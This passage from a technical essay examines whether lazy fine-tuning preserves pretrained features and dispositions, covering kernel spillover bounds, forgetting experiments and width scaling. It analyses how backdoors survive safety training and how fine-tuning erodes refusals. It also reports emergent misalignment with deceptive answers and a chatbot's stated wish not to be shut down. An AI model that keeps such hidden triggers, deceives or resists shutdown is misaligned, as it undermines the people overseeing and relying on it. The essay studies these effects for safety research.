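Training the readout alone fell 14 points short of ordinary fine-tuning, and 17 points short on RTE, a test of whether one sentence follows from another. So fine-tuning improved this model well beyond what a new readout on the old features could achieve.

In ordinary fine-tuning with a new readout, the features moved a long way and the readout stayed the same size, which looks like almost the opposite of the fourth premise. The readout could have changed direction without changing size, but on CB, another sentence-pair task, two-dimensional maps of the trained model show the readout's rows almost exactly where they started.

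When the readout was trained first, the features moved about a tenth as far during whole-network training, yet the hidden weights accounted for almost all of the initial change in output. Both cases used the same learning rate for whole-network training, so it does not explain the difference. The shares in the last row need some care because they come from the kernel at the start of whole-network training and assume plain gradient descent, whereas the runs used Adam for ten epochs.

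Tomihari and Sato multiplied the starting readout by factors between 0.1 and 100 to test the effect of its size. Larger readouts almost always led to smaller feature changes, apart from some irregular results on CB, which has only 225 training examples.

A chat model that keeps its pretrained readout resembles the last column of the table more than the middle one, because it starts with a trained readout and often a modest residual. I therefore expect its features to move little but still account for much of the change in its answers. Kowsher and Chen's measurements on LLaMA-3-8B fit that expectation, since the readout's weights changed less than most hidden weights. The RoBERTa experiments cover one model size, so they don't show what happens as width grows.

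### Whether features stand still in the lazy regime

It seems odd to call lazy features static if tiny feature changes can have such large effects, and St-Arnaud and colleagues object to the description for this reason. They prove that the inner product h(x)·h(x′) of two inputs' last-layer features changes during training, and that with probability 1 it still changes at infinite width.

The worked example from the earlier sections shows how this can be true alongside Yang and Hu's result that similarities between features stay fixed in the lazy limit. With hidden weights wⱼ = ±1, the inner product of the features with themselves is n. After the training step it is

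n + f₀ + ¼.

If f₀ = 1, the sum rises by 1.25 at both widths, from 100 to 101.25 at width 100 and from 10,000 to 10,001.25 at width 10,000. The average per unit, which is the quantity in Yang and Hu's theorem, rises by 1.25% at width 100 and by 0.0125% at width 10,000.

Both descriptions are correct, and which one matters depends on what uses the features. A new readout trained from scratch depends on the average similarities. The existing readout depends on how each feature moves, and gradient descent moves each one in the direction that this readout amplifies. A measurement of average similarity could therefore show no change in a model's representations even when changes in them have substantially altered its outputs.

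The experiment in *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel* supports the objection less well than the proof does. St-Arnaud and colleagues trained ReLU networks with two hidden layers on text and measured how far the last hidden layer moved. The total distance rose from 4.90 at width 10,000 to 10.56 at width 30,000, and the largest change in any single unit rose from 0.096 to 0.138. In the lazy limit, single-unit changes should shrink as width grows and the total should level off. Neither happened, so these networks may not have been close enough to the limit to provide much evidence about it.

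### Frozen features or further feature learning

A wide network does not have to be lazy in fine-tuning. Lauditi, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2025), in *Transfer Learning in Infinite Width Feature Learning Networks*, analysed infinitely wide networks under µP, the scaling that keeps features changing at any width. They gave each stage its own richness setting, γ₁ for pretraining and γ₂ for the second task. As γ₂ approaches zero, the second stage becomes lazy. They use "fine-tuning" for this lazy case only, and in their linear models it amounts to training a readout on frozen features.

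For those linear models they derived the error on the second task. With unlimited pretraining data, it simplifies to

(1 − ν) × [1 − α²(1 − 1/(1 + χν)²)].

Here ν < 1 is the number of examples of the second task divided by the number of input dimensions. The alignment α is 1 for identical tasks and 0 for unrelated ones, and χ measures how strongly pretraining amplified the direction that mattered for the first task. Learning the second task from scratch gives an error of 1 − ν.

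With ν = ½ and χ = 2, learning from scratch gives 0.5. Training only a readout on the frozen pretrained features gives 0.125 if the tasks are identical, 0.41 if α = ½ and 0.5 if they are unrelated. With this much pretraining data, frozen features never do worse than learning from scratch.

Pretrained features can hurt when pretraining data are limited, because pretraining then amplifies noise as well. They can also hurt when pretraining is extremely rich and collapses everything into a single direction. The error is then 1 − α², even with plentiful pretraining data and any number of examples of the second task, because the readout cannot recover information that the features no longer carry. At α = ½ the error is 0.75, which is worse than learning from scratch with ν = ½.

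Letting the features keep changing avoids that limit. Lauditi and colleagues found that this often helped when pretraining data were limited or when the second task had few examples. Strong feature learning could do harm when the second task had plenty of data. In simulations at width 20,000, they pretrained a network on a linear function and then trained it on the square of that function. A higher γ₂ sped up early progress on the new task but caused more forgetting of the old one, and an intermediate value gave the best balance.

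These results give some support to the idea that keeping features fixed preserves old abilities. But the networks are infinitely wide in the theory and very wide in the simulations, and their features still change by an amount that γ₂ controls. Since γ₂ is chosen when setting up the training, width does not determine whether the representations stay fixed.

### What experiments find inside fine-tuned models

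Researchers who study the internals of fine-tuned models tend to look for surviving or new computations rather than testing whether training was lazy. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) summarizes earlier work as showing that fine-tuning mainly adjusts existing circuits (sets of connected components that together perform a task), with the changes concentrated in higher layers.

The clearest support comes from small models. In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) pretrained transformers to count particular letters in artificial strings, mostly the letter a, and then fine-tuned the models to count b. In some of the fine-tuning data, b appeared exactly one more time than a, so a model could succeed by counting a and adding one. They call such a small addition to an old ability a wrapper.

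After fine-tuning of this kind at a low learning rate, deleting 5 to 15 neurons restored the ability to count a and damaged the new ability correspondingly. A linear probe could also still recover the count of a from intermediate layers. At a learning rate ten times higher, the probe did worse if pretraining had included few examples of counting b.

In that hardest case, retraining on the old task restored the ability in about 3,000 steps, compared with 4,500 for a network that had learned to count only b. When pretraining had included more counting of b, recovery took between 100 and 1,000 steps.

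Jain and colleagues also trained models on simple children's stories and then fine-tuned them to stop writing plot twists. Most of their methods left twists in at least 31% of stories. The most effective one reduced the figure to 12%, matching a control model that had seen no twists in pretraining. After 30 steps of retraining to write twists, the figure rose to 44% or 56%, depending on the earlier learning rate, and to 31% in the control. Nearly all the percentages are multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests small samples.

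This is good evidence that old computations can survive when behaviour changes, but it only loosely supports the idea that fine-tuning changes just the readout. When Jain and colleagues could locate a wrapper, it was often in neurons or layers in the second half of the network, not just in the final linear map. The wrapper also changed what the model did, so being able to revive an old ability doesn't show that the model kept its disposition to use it.

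*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) compares the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, a two-billion-parameter model from Google. It uses a crosscoder, which describes the activations of both models with one shared dictionary of concepts. Each concept has one direction in the base model and another in the chat model. If the base direction has length zero, the concept seems to be new in the chat model.

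A standard crosscoder trained on the middle layer labelled 3,176 concepts as exclusive to the chat model. Most of these labels were unreliable, because the standard training penalty can shrink a weak base direction to zero even when the base model uses the concept, and the crosscoder can represent the same concept in the base model through other entries. Minder and colleagues still found concepts specific to the chat model when they used a different training rule that largely avoids both problems. These concepts included false information, personal questions and several kinds of refusal trigger, and they helped account for the differences between the two models' predictions.

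If chat training attached new, more specific triggers to an existing direction, that would reconcile this finding with the earlier evidence that base models already contain the direction that controls refusal. Part of the disposition to refuse would then lie in representations that fine-tuning created in the middle layers, and the second and fourth premises would both fail there.

According to Minder and colleagues, there is no conclusive evidence for the general claim that fine-tuning mostly repurposes existing abilities. The tools for comparing models can also miss changes, so a finding that few features changed may partly reflect the method. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) cites evidence that standard crosscoders are biased towards shared features, and *Delta-Crosscoder* describes existing versions as too insensitive to detect the subtle shifts that narrow fine-tuning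 causes.

The choice of task matters too. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, note that earlier circuit studies often used tasks the model could already do. They instead traced circuits at successive points in LoRA training for five kinds of mathematics problem on which the pretrained models did poorly. The components in the circuits stayed much the same, but the connections between them changed two to three times as much as the components did, relative to the starting number of each. Most of the added and deleted connections were in the middle layers, and the early layers hardly changed.

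Wang and colleagues defined a circuit as the 5% of connections with the highest importance scores, so a connection near the cut-off can enter or leave the circuit after a slight change in its score. Still, their result fits the theory's prediction for tasks with a large residual, and it is hard to describe as a new readout of old features.

Their study is also the only one of these studies of language models to cover a range of sizes, with models of 1.4, 2.7 and 6.7 billion parameters. But the models come from different families (Pythia, GPT-Neo and OPT) and were pretrained differently, so a difference between them could not be attributed to size. None of these studies fine-tunes otherwise identical language models of several widths on the same data and measures how far their features move.

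## Why small weight changes can still change behaviour

The fifth premise is that a model which keeps its representations also keeps its dispositions. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) reports evidence against this from transformers pretrained on sentences from an artificial grammar. When trained further on sentences that never used some of the grammar's rules, the models quickly stopped applying those rules, but their internal representations deteriorated only after much longer training. Cao and colleagues found something similar in chat models, which refused less often even though harmfulness remained linearly decodable from their representations.

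Lazy training allows the same split, and the theory gives a formula for how far the outputs change.

### How training on one input changes another

Lee and colleagues solve the linearized model exactly for squared loss. After training to convergence on inputs X with targets y, its output on any other input x′ is

f(x′) = f₀(x′) + K(x′, X) K(X, X)⁻¹ (y − f₀(X)).

Here f₀ is the output before training, y − f₀(X) contains the residuals, and K(x′, X) contains the kernel similarities between x′ and each training input. The inverse matrix K(X, X)⁻¹ corrects for similarities among the training inputs, so that ten near-copies of an example count for little more than one. The change in output on an input x′ outside the training data therefore depends on the residuals and on how closely x′ resembles the training inputs in its tangent features.

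Width n could matter only through the kernel K, because n does not appear in the formula itself. K approaches a fixed function as networks with random starting weights get wider. For a pretrained model, the formula applies with the empirical NTK as K, as long as fine-tuning stays close to linear.

Suppose f measures how strongly a model refuses a request, and K(x, x) = 1 for every request. A developer finds that the model wrongly refuses a harmless request x and fine-tunes it until f(x) falls from 1 to 0, a residual of −1. If a harmful request also starts at 1 and has a similarity of 0.9 to x, its refusal score falls by 0.9, to 0.1. If its similarity is only 0.05, the score falls by 0.05, to 0.95. In the wide limit, these changes don't depend on the network's width.

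Small similarities can add up over a dataset. Suppose training lowers the output from 1 to 0 on 100 inputs, each with a similarity of 0.05 to x′. If the 100 inputs have a similarity s to one another, the output on x′ falls by

100 × 0.05 / (1 + 99s).

If the training inputs are near-copies of one another, with s close to 1, the untrained output falls about 0.05 times as far as each trained output. This ratio rises to 0.10 if s = 0.5, 0.46 if s = 0.1, and 5 if the training inputs are all orthogonal to one another. A large and varied dataset can therefore change a behaviour even when the behaviour has low similarity to each training example.

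### Dispositions that show only on rare inputs

Some dispositions appear only on inputs that ordinary fine-tuning data never include, such as a request for help with a bank robbery or a prompt that contains a backdoor's trigger. According to the formula, such a disposition can survive fine-tuning if the training data have little kernel similarity to these rare inputs, or if the model already answers the training data as the developer wants, so that the residual is close to zero.

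Training on safe conversations without the trigger could fail to remove an unknown backdoor for two reasons. The kernel similarity between those conversations and prompts containing the trigger may be small, so training on the former barely changes the model's outputs on the latter. The residual is also small because the model already behaves well on the safe conversations, which leaves gradient descent almost nothing to correct. Adam can still take full-sized steps on a small residual, so the backdoor is less protected under Adam. If the developer knows the trigger and trains on prompts that contain it, the similarity and the residual are both large, and training overwrites the behaviour.

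This explanation of how a backdoor can survive safety training does not rely on network width, and it does not account for why Anthropic's backdoors were more persistent in larger models.

Differences in kernel similarity could also explain why the Llama model lost more refusals after fine-tuning on ordinary instructions than on mathematics, since harmful requests are also phrased as instructions. But kernel similarity depends on tangent features rather than wording or topic, so it can't be determined just by reading two prompts.

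### A lower bound on spillover

Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) proved in *Local Edits, Global Spillover* that fine-tuning on a few examples must sometimes change a model's outputs on other inputs. They define spillover as half the average squared change in output over an evaluation population, which can be any set of inputs whose outputs the developer did not mean to change.

Their central quantity is tangent-space overlap. The gradients on the fine-tuning examples span a small subspace of all the directions in which the weights could move. If the weights move one unit in some direction v within that subspace, the outputs on the evaluation population change, to first order, by an average squared amount

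vᵀ K_eval v,

where K_eval is the average of ∇f(x) ∇f(x)ᵀ over that population. The overlap γ is the square root of the smallest such value for any unit direction v in the subspace. A large γ means that fine-tuning has no direction available to it that leaves the evaluation outputs alone.

The theorem then gives

spillover ≥ c (γ ‖r‖ / σ)²,

where ‖r‖ is the size of the starting residuals, σ is the largest singular value of the matrix of training gradients, and c is a constant. In the refusal example, with the harmful request as the whole evaluation population, γ is 0.9 and both ‖r‖ and σ are 1. The squared change there is 0.81, which is (γ‖r‖/σ)².

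The proof reverses the usual argument about lazy training by putting a lower bound on how much the evaluation outputs change. To fit the new data, the weights have to move at least about ‖r‖/σ. Each gradient descent step combines gradients on the training examples. These gradients hardly rotate during lazy training, so nearly all the movement stays in the subspace they spanned at the start. To first order, moving in any direction in that subspace changes the evaluation outputs by at least γ per unit of movement. The nonlinear part of the change is too small to cancel this linear part if the residuals are small relative to the network's curvature.

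The theorem does not assume infinite width, but a wider network can meet its conditions more easily because, as Liu and colleagues found, curvature falls with width under NTK scaling. If γ and σ stay the same as the network widens, lazy training guarantees the spillover.

Awasthi and colleagues tested the idea on a linear model and on a network with one attention layer, the component that lets a transformer combine information from different tokens. They pretrained each model on two artificial populations, A and B, then fine-tuned it on a few examples from A with changed targets and measured the spillover, meaning the change on B. Inputs from each population lay close to a six-dimensional subspace. With 32 fine-tuning examples, average spillover rose from 0.0026 to 0.1555 in the linear model, and from 0.0062 to 0.1493 in the attention network, as the two subspaces went from sharing no directions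 to sharing all six.

In another experiment, spreading out the inputs from B moved them further from the fine-tuning examples, but spillover increased. Distance between inputs is therefore not a general guide to spillover. The increase is less surprising given that, in a linear model, the change in output is proportional to the length of the input.

The theorem covers squared loss and gradient descent, not cross-entropy or Adam. Its lower bound on spillover also weakens as the fine-tuning set grows, because more examples add directions to the subspace, and a single direction with little effect on the evaluation population is enough to make γ small. The subspace has one dimension for each pair of example and output, and a language model has an output for each token in its vocabulary, so the bound may be very weak for language models even with a small dataset, though spillover could still be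 large.

### Moving less and moving elsewhere

Developers often try to limit side effects by keeping the weights close to their pretrained values, with a low learning rate, early stopping or a penalty on distance. In Awasthi and colleagues' attention network, such a penalty greatly reduced how far the weights moved, but spillover remained large wherever overlap was large.

In the refusal example, adding the penalty (λ/2)‖θ − θ₀‖² with λ = 1 halves how far the weights move. Refusal of x then falls by 0.5 and refusal of the harmful request by 0.45. Both changes are half as large as before, so the ratio of spillover to intended change stays the same.

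The developer could instead move the weights along the part of x's gradient that is orthogonal to the harmful request's gradient, which would leave refusal of the harmful request unchanged to first order. That part has length √(1 − 0.81), or about 0.44, so the weights have to move 1/0.44, or about 2.3 units, to bring f(x) down to 0. This harmless solution is more than twice as far from the pretrained weights as the harmful one, so a penalty on distance favours the harmful one.

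Training on x and the harmful request together, with the harmful request's old output as its target, leads to this same solution. Joint training can also protect refusals of requests that the developer left out. Suppose the developer trains on x and on one harmful request whose refusal should stay at 1, and these two have a similarity of 0.8. The refusal of a third request with a similarity of 0.9 to both would then fall by 0.5, compared with 0.9 if the developer had trained on x alone.

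Experiments on language models fit this account. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) reports that including pretraining data in fine-tuning greatly reduces forgetting, and that text generated by the model can be used instead. Most of its experiments used models of at most 46 million parameters. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) studied models that learned facts about new entities. How much they forgot depended not only on the size of the dataset but also on how much the new entities overlapped with those the models had already learned. Self-distillation, which trains a model to match its own earlier outputs, substantially reduced the forgetting.

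Other methods explicitly control the direction of each update. *CrispEdit* (2026) uses curvature to find directions in which an edit does little damage to existing capabilities. It presents this as less restrictive than holding the representations fixed, which can make an edit too conservative.

### Where small overlap protects

The same mathematics supports the hopeful side of the inference when overlap is small. Doan, Bennani and colleagues (2020), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting through the NTK Overlap Matrix*, derived an upper limit on forgetting in the lazy regime. For one new task, the sum of squared changes on the old task's inputs is at most

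σ_old² × cos²θ × ‖M r‖².

Here σ_old measures how strongly the old outputs can respond to the weights, θ is the smallest angle between the subspaces spanned by the two tasks' tangent features, and M rescales the residuals r. If the subspaces are orthogonal or the residuals are zero, forgetting is zero. For the request with a similarity of 0.05, the limit is 0.0025, exactly the square of its change.

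In lazy training, the tangent features barely change, so subspaces that start out orthogonal stay nearly orthogonal throughout. A developer could in principle check for orthogonality once, before training.

Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* that high dimension does not guarantee a small overlap between fine-tuning updates and the directions in weight space that control a behaviour such as refusal. The overlap would usually be small if updates were random. If 1,000 directions control refusals in a model with 8 billion weights, a random update has on average one eight-millionth of its squared length in those directions, and a larger model would reduce that share further. But fine-tuning updates are not random, they argue, and an update that starts out orthogonal to the sensitive directions may not remain so.

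Their explanation is that the gradient changes as the weights move. If the curvature of the fine-tuning loss turns the gradient towards the sensitive directions, movement along them grows as the square of training time t, and the loss of safety grows as t⁴. Doubling the length of a short run would therefore multiply the loss of safety by sixteen. This degradation follows only if the curvature couples the two tasks in this way, although they call it inevitable. They did not measure the coupling because doing so required too much computation.

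In a linear model, the weights can start moving along the sensitive directions partway through training only if the examples' gradients have components along those directions that cancel at first and later stop cancelling. If every example's gradient is orthogonal to those directions, the weights never move along them. Checking each example's kernel similarity is therefore a stronger test than checking only the dataset's average gradient.

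### Overlap inside language models

In emergent misalignment, a model fine-tuned on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, begins to give harmful or deceptive answers to unrelated questions. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, tested eight models and 13 fine-tuning datasets and found that models with similar overall rates of misalignment could misbehave in very different ways. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports that stopping training early usually avoids the effect while keeping over 90% of performance on the new task. Training on reckless medical advice was an exception because the misalignment appeared early, as the model learned the task itself.

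Awasthi and colleagues suggested tangent-space overlap as an explanation but did not test it on language models. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found a related pattern in activations. Fine-tuning shifted the activations for training prompts and unrelated evaluation prompts in partly the same directions.

*Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) compared gradients, which is closer to measuring the kernel. It compared the gradients on 6,000 examples of insecure code and 6,000 closely matched examples of secure code with the gradients on harmful answers from a misaligned model. In a misaligned Mistral model with 24 billion parameters, a random insecure example had a higher similarity than a secure one 86.5% of the time, where chance would give 50%. In a misaligned Qwen model with 32 billion parameters, the figure was 60.4%.

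The same comparison on the models before the insecure-code training gave 43.1% and 55.2%. In the lazy regime, the kernel hardly changes, so the similarity should have been present before training. Its appearance during training suggests that the tangent features changed and that emergent misalignment is not a purely lazy effect. However, the comparison used only compressed gradients from the last four transformer blocks, so it could have missed a similarity elsewhere in the starting models.

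Gradients computed before training can help predict ordinary losses of safety. In an experiment cited by Reddy and colleagues, He, Xia and Henderson chose 100 harmless examples whose gradients resembled those of harmful examples. Training on them raised the success rate of attacks on the model to over 70%, compared with 13% for 100 random examples. Reddy and colleagues took Tulu 3, a public fine-tuning collection of 939,343 examples, and removed the 20% with gradients most like those of unsafe answers, as computed in a model of only 0.6 billion parameters. An automated attack then succeeded 37% of the time against a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on the remaining examples, down from 47.7% with the full collection. Removing the 20% that another language model had judged least safe from their text barely lowered the rate, to 47.3%.

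Springer and colleagues scored seven datasets by combining the weight change each one caused with a measure of how sensitive safe answers are to weight changes in each direction. After full fine-tuning of two models, with 1.7 and 3 billion parameters, datasets of bad medical and financial advice scored about as high as openly harmful data, and harmless datasets generally scored lower. With LoRA, the score did not clearly track harmfulness. Computing the score requires the finished weight change, so it cannot be used to predict the effect of a dataset before training. The score also increases with the size of that change, so it does not measure only the overlap with sensitive directions.

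The readout's part of the kernel depends on the inner product of two inputs' last-layer features, and it can be far from zero even when the texts differ. In *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models*, Tomihari (2026) measured the cosine similarity of these features between distinct samples (1 means the same direction, 0 means orthogonal). The average was 0.61 in Pythia-2.8B and 0.66 in Qwen2.5-3B. Tomihari also proves that if these inner products are never negative, the readout's part of an update that rewards a token pushes that token up more than any other in every context. An opening word learned from ordinary answers could therefore become more likely at the start of an answer to a harmful request.

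In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) strengthened 24 traits one at a time, by training or prompting. They used two Qwen models with 9 billion parameters and a Nemotron model with 120 billion. The other traits typically moved about a quarter as far as the target. Fine-tuning on examples of cooperation, for instance, made all three models more willing to comply with harmful requests.

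The neural tangent kernel is symmetric, so in the simplest case training trait A should move trait B about as much as training B moves A. For supervised fine-tuning, forecasts based on this symmetry correlated at only 0.18 with the measured spillover between traits. The kernel account could still hold, because traits start with different residuals and the kernel for Adam is not symmetric. But much of the spillover did not depend on which trait was trained. In the 9-billion-parameter chat model, the average shift pointed towards its base model, as if almost any fine-tuning partly undid the chat training.

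### Whether overlap changes with size

If overlap shrank as models grew, the inference could still hold in a modified form, in which size protects dispositions by separating them from the new data. Some measurements suggest that overlap does shrink. *Why Larger Models Learn More* (2026) describes models whose pretraining data occasionally included a rare task. In a model with 20 million parameters, the gradient from ordinary text had an average cosine similarity of 0.10 to the task's gradient. With 1 billion parameters, the average was 0.00008, which is indistinguishable from zero. *Gradient Vaccine* (2020) likewise found more interference between languages in a smaller translation model.

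Related inputs do not seem to separate the way unrelated ones do. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) compared gradients for different wordings of the same task. Their average cosine similarity was 0.54 in a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, and the wordings conflicted about as severely in one with 8 billion. The earlier calculation for a single Adam step showed the same difference between related and unrelated inputs.

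Reddy and colleagues made the comparison that comes closest to measuring a disposition. They repeated their insecure-code test on five Qwen models that had not become misaligned, estimating the probability that insecure code was more similar to harmful answers than secure code was. This probability rose from 50.7% at 0.5 billion parameters to 59.0% at 14 billion, then fell to 55.2% at 32 billion. Because it measures only which kind of code is more similar to harmful answers, and not how much insecure code overlaps with them, it cannot settle whether the overlap is smaller in larger models, but the results give no sign that it disappears.

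Other studies compare how training data affect outputs in models of different sizes. In *Small-to-Large Generalization*, Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025) used linearized image networks of different widths to estimate how each training example affects a prediction. Estimates from networks 1,000 times smaller than the largest predicted its behaviour on ImageNet almost as well as its own estimates did, with correlations of 0.19 and 0.21 respectively. Both correlations are low, so the method missed much of the influence at every width. *Generalization Analogies* (2023) fine-tuned language models with LoRA and tested them on 69 shifts from one kind of data to another. The accuracies of a 7-billion-parameter model and a 30-billion-parameter model had a correlation of 0.90. Hunter and colleagues also found that the best predictor of spillover in one model was the spillover in the others, with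 a correlation of 0.71 for supervised fine-tuning.

The kinds of texts that count as similar may still change with model size. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) looked for the training texts that most influenced a chatbot's stated wish not to be shut down. For a model with 810 million parameters, the top 20 texts all shared short strings of words with the conversation but had little to do with its meaning. For a model with 52 billion, the top texts shared few words with the conversation but were related to it at a more abstract level. In larger models, training data that share only words with a harmful request may therefore affect the refusal less, and data that share only an idea with the request may affect it more.

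## Whether wider networks forget less

Researchers test this by training networks that differ only in width on a sequence of tasks, then measuring how much worse each network has become at the earlier ones. Most of this work on continual learning uses small image classifiers.

### Wider networks kept more of the old tasks

Mirzadeh and colleagues ran two such tests. Rotated MNIST has five tasks of handwritten digits, each rotated 22.5 degrees further than the last. Split CIFAR-100 divides 100 classes of small photographs into 20 tasks of five classes each. The networks trained on the tasks in order, making five passes through each task's data without returning to it later. Forgetting is the gap between a network's best accuracy on a task and its accuracy after the final task, averaged over all tasks but the last.

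| Test | Width | Accuracy just after learning each task | Final accuracy | Forgetting (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated MNIST, fully connected | 32 | 95.5% | 65.9% | 36.9 |
| | 128 | 96.0% | 70.8% | 31.5 |
| | 512 | 96.4% | 72.6% | 29.6 |
| | 2,048 | 96.6% | 75.2% | 26.7 |
| Split CIFAR-100, WideResNet | 1× | 81.1% | 47.1% | 37.3 |
| | 2× | 82.9% | 49.7% | 34.9 |
| | 4× | 83.9% | 53.8% | 33.8 |
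| | 8× | 87.5% | 59.7% | 29.4 |

The wider networks also learned each new task slightly better, so they did not forget less because they learned less. Extra depth didn't have the same effect. Among WideResNets with about 3.6 million parameters, a 10-layer network forgot 29.4 points and a narrower 28-layer network forgot 36.2.

Wider networks forgot modestly less. On Split CIFAR-100, replaying 100 stored images from earlier tasks limited the narrowest network's forgetting to 24.7 points, a larger improvement than making the network eight times wider.

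### Distances and angles

Mirzadeh and colleagues proposed lazy training as one explanation. If the weights move a distance D while the network learns a new task, the loss on the old task can rise by at most D × G, where G is the largest gradient of the old loss within that distance.

They found that wider networks stayed closer to their first-task weights, but they measured this distance relative to the size of the weight vector, while the bound uses the absolute distance D. In the worked example from the earlier sections, the relative distance shrank as width grew but the absolute distance did not. The measurements are consistent with lazy training, but they don't show that D shrank.

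A second explanation concerns direction. A small training step on a new task changes the old loss by about

−η ∇L_old · ∇L_new,

which is zero if the two gradients are at right angles. Mirzadeh and colleagues compared the gradient at the end of the first task with the gradients at the end of later tasks, and found angles closer to 90 degrees in wider networks. They took each gradient at a different setting of the weights, however, while the formula needs both at nearly the same setting.

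NTK theory doesn't generally predict that gradients from different tasks will be orthogonal. Widening a lazy network doesn't shrink its kernel, so forgetting need not fall to zero when tasks overlap.

One of their other experiments fits the lazy explanation poorly. In a network with three hidden layers of 64 units, forgetting was 37.2 points. Widening all three layers to 1,024 units reduced it to 27.8. Widening only the first reduced it to 29.8, nearly four-fifths of that benefit, while widening only the second or third left it at about 37. Liu and colleagues had found that a narrow layer inside a wide network generally breaks the linear approximation, yet widening the first layer helped even with two narrow layers above it.

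### Training for ten times as long

*On the Disconnect Between Theory and Practice of Neural Networks* (Wenger, Dangel and Kristiadi, 2023) tested whether wider networks still forget less when they are trained long enough to learn each task fully. The experiments trained 10-layer WideResNets of increasing width on Split CIFAR-100 and two similar sequences of image tasks, once with five passes through each task's data and once with 50.

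Forgetting fell as width grew when the networks were trained for five passes, but not when they were trained for 50. After 50 passes, the weights had moved a long way even in networks wider than those in common use. On Rotated MNIST, a shallow fully connected network forgot less as its width grew, and the relative movement of its weights approached zero. But it was trained for only five passes, so the result doesn't show whether the advantage would last with longer training.

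Wenger and colleagues attribute most of the benefit in the short runs to incomplete learning. Their wider WideResNets reached lower peak accuracy after five passes, so they had less accuracy to lose. Incomplete learning can't explain the results of Mirzadeh and colleagues, whose wider networks had higher accuracy just after learning each task. The difference may come from tuning, since Mirzadeh and colleagues chose the learning rate separately for each network, while Wenger and colleagues used one rate for all their WideResNets.

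Their other test asked whether wide networks are close enough to linear for a theorem about fast training to apply. The theorem concerns natural gradient descent, a method that uses curvature as well as slope. It requires the Jacobian J, the matrix whose rows are the training examples' tangent features, to stay nearly constant around the starting weights θ₀:

‖J(θ) − J(θ₀)‖ ≤ (C/3) √λ_min, with C no larger than ½.

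The condition must hold for every θ within a distance of 3‖r‖/√λ_min, where r is the starting residual and λ_min is the smallest eigenvalue of the kernel matrix. Wenger and colleagues drew random weight settings at that distance and calculated the C each would need. A single value above ½ violates the condition.

The first and easiest test used a network with one hidden layer and 16 artificial data points. λ_min rose sharply at a width of about 500, but C remained above ½ even at a width of 10 million. In theory, the change in the Jacobian for this network shrinks only as n^(−1/6), where n is the width, so reducing it tenfold requires a network a million times wider. For a WideResNet on 400 CIFAR-10 images, C was many orders of magnitude too large, and adding data made it larger still.

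Failing this test doesn't prove that a network trains nonlinearly. The condition is sufficient for fast training but not necessary, and it covers a whole ball of weight settings, most of which training never visits. The forgetting experiment is more direct evidence against relying on width.

### The scaling rule decides

Graldi, Breccia and colleagues (2025), in *The Importance of Being Lazy*, reconciled the conflicting results by varying the parameterization along with the width. They trained six-layer residual networks on Split-CIFAR10, which has five tasks of two classes each. Wider networks forgot less under NTK scaling but not under µP, which keeps features changing at any width. The curves for the wider networks under µP almost coincided.

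Forgetting was measured as the share of peak accuracy that a network lost, to avoid the problem of incomplete learning. A network that falls from 100% to 80% has lost 20% by this measure, and one that falls from 40% to 30% has lost 25%, although it lost fewer percentage points.

They also repeated the comparison of training lengths under NTK scaling. With longer training, features changed more, forgetting rose and the advantage of width shrank. This fits the results of both earlier groups, because a short run can keep a wide network close to lazy, while a long one takes it out of that regime.

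They then varied laziness directly with a parameter, γ₀. Their µP networks divide the output by a factor proportional to γ₀√n and multiply the learning rate by one proportional to γ₀²n. Setting γ₀ = 1 gives µP, and moving γ₀ towards zero makes the network lazy. A small γ₀ enlarges the output, as a large α does in Chizat and colleagues' account.

Graldi and colleagues made NTK scaling and µP scaling agree at a width of 64, so a network of width n under NTK scaling is the same as a µP network of that width with γ₀ = 8/√n.

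| Width | Equivalent γ₀ under NTK scaling | γ₀ under µP |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 1 | 1 |
| 256 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1,024 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 4,096 | 0.125 | 1 |

Widening a network under NTK scaling also makes its training lazier, so an experiment that uses only this scaling can't separate the effect of width from the effect of laziness.

When Graldi and colleagues varied γ₀, which controls the degree of feature learning, independently of width, forgetting on Split-CIFAR10 stayed low up to a γ₀ of about 0.1 and then rose sharply. The change in features followed nearly the same curve, as measured by comparing the similarities between inputs' activations before and after training on later tasks. Wider networks forgot somewhat less, but only when γ₀ was below about 0.1.

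### Two tasks in the small network

The worked example can be extended to show why laziness matters more than size. Give each hidden unit two input weights, uⱼ for the first task's input and vⱼ for the second's, along with its readout weight aⱼ. The two inputs are orthogonal, and the outputs are

f₁ = c Σⱼ aⱼuⱼ and f₂ = c Σⱼ aⱼvⱼ.

All the weights start at +1 or −1, with signs that cancel exactly, so both outputs start at zero. As before, a single step on the first task raises f₁ to 1. The network then learns the second task in very small steps until f₂ is also 1.

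Learning the second task does not change any uⱼ, because the second task's input does not use them. It does change the readout weights aⱼ, which both tasks share. Each aⱼ changes at a rate proportional to vⱼ, and each vⱼ at a rate proportional to aⱼ. Solving these equations shows that f₁ is multiplied by cosh τ, where τ measures how far the weights must move and depends on the multiplier c.

| Scaling | τ at width 100 | Error on first task | τ at width 10,000 | Error on first task |
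|---|---|---|---|---|
| NTK, c = 1/√n | 0.05 | 0.0012 | 0.005 | 0.000012 |
| µP, c = 1/n | 0.40 | 0.081 | 0.40 | 0.081 |
| µP with the dial at 0.1, c = 10/n | 0.05 | 0.0012 | 0.05 | 0.0012 |

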